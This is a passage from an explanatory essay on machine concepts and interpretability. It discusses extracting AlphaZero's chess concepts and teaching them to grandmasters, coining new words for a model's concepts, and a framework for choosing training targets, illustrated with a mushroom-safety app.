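Among the directions that do, they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. In a simplified example, z⁺ is (3, 1, 5) and z⁻ is (1, 1, 5). The direction (1, 0, 0) gives 3 for the good continuation and 1 for the bad one, and ignores the numbers that are the same in both.

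Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept applied, and trained it on some of those positions. They kept a concept only if this training taught it to the weaker version, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because directions taken from human games could reconstruct them about as well as directions from AlphaZero's games could, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

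Finally, they tried to teach some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
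| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for pieces that players normally value at much less. A grandmaster described another of AlphaZero's ideas for the same concept as "not natural".

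Four people is a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Across the 13 concepts they tested, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles, with a reported standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, gains spread this way imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

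It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts or only started to look for stranger moves, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. The researchers controlled for this with the weaker version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no such control for the grandmasters. A second group who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts.

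Even so, the design is a good model for checking whether a person has learned a concept from a machine. The grandmasters had to apply what they had learned to positions they hadn't seen, so feeling that they understood it wasn't enough.

### New words for a model's concepts

Schut and colleagues avoided words because describing a new concept in ordinary language will make it sound like an old one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words instead. One of their examples is a unit in a language model that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the model has the human concept of sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", would remind people that the model's concept probably differs from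 the human one in ways nobody has worked out.

This would also avoid some of the trouble behind Strawson's objection. Zoologists kept the word "fish" when they changed the concept, so people could argue about whales without noticing that they meant different things by it. With two words, the gardening app could say that a mushroom is a plant in the everyday sense but not in the sense that matters for weedkiller.

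As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the embeddings of those words, using examples of preferred answers. With two of the words, they taught the model human concepts, the length of an answer and the diversity of several answers, and people could then use those words in ordinary prompts. Another word stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, so that people could prompt with it and study the answers.

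Hewitt and colleagues argue that we need new words for models' concepts even if a long description in existing words could convey any of them, because long descriptions are hard to use and to combine. A short word like "house" is easy to build on, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also expect models' concepts to diverge from ours once models are better than people at a task, as in chess, so there will still be concepts to name as models improve. That seems right for skills that people don't have, but it doesn't follow that models will also diverge from us on furniture or animals.

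A new word makes a concept easier to refer to, but Hewitt and colleagues accept that this isn't the same as understanding it. People might still take the machine's "sentiment" to mean ordinary sentiment, with only a letter added to the word. To show that they had learned the concept, they would have to pass something like the grandmasters' test by predicting which new texts the word applies to.

### Choosing a target

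Developers who have to choose between a human concept and a more accurate one can work through four questions:

1. Is there an external criterion for the answer? If not, the human concept is the right target.
2. How good is the criterion? If it is a proxy, does it agree with other measures of the same thing, for every group it will affect?
3. Who has to understand the output, and what will they do with it?
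4. Can the developers test whether a translation into human terms works?

An app that tells people whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat can be judged by a clear external criterion, which is whether eating the mushroom makes people ill. Many English speakers sort fungi into mushrooms, which they think of as edible, and toadstools, which they think of as poisonous, but "toadstool" has no scientific definition. Training the app on what people call toadstools would be a serious mistake, because people tend to apply the word to brightly coloured species, while the death cap, which causes many of the fatal poisonings, is rather plain and resembles some edible mushrooms.

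Poisoning records are the obvious way to measure the criterion, but they have the same kind of flaw as health costs. They cover only the species that people eat, so a deadly mushroom that everybody avoids looks safe. Symptoms of death cap poisoning also tend to start six hours or more after the meal, so a victim may blame something else. Chemical tests don't have these flaws, but they find only the toxins that chemists look for. The developers should check both sources and treat a species as unsafe if either contains evidence that it is. When neither has information about a species, experienced foragers may know something useful, although their answers will add less as the app's own predictions improve.

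A forager needs more than the word "safe" from the app, because a photograph can miss the part of the mushroom that matters. The app could translate its prediction into signs that a person can check, such as a ring on the stem and a sac at its base. To test the translation, the developers could ask three groups of people to sort photographs of mushrooms they haven't seen before, and count how often each group agrees with the app. The first group would get no explanations, the second would get explanations that belong to other mushrooms, and the third would get the real ones. If the groups agreed with the app on 60, 65 and 90 per cent of the photographs, to use invented numbers, the translation would be responsible for the 25 points between the second and third groups. The developers should also count how often people call a poisonous mushroom safe, since an average can hide a few fatal mistakes.

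If the translation fails, the developers could restrict the app to warnings or have it send doubtful cases to a mycologist. The weedkiller app doesn't need a translation, because the worst outcome is a wasted bottle and the gardener will see within weeks whether it worked. Even where users can't learn the better concept, going back to the human one makes sense only if its mistakes are less serious than the mistakes users would miss in a model they can't follow. "Toadstool" doesn't meet that condition, because its mistakes can be fatal.
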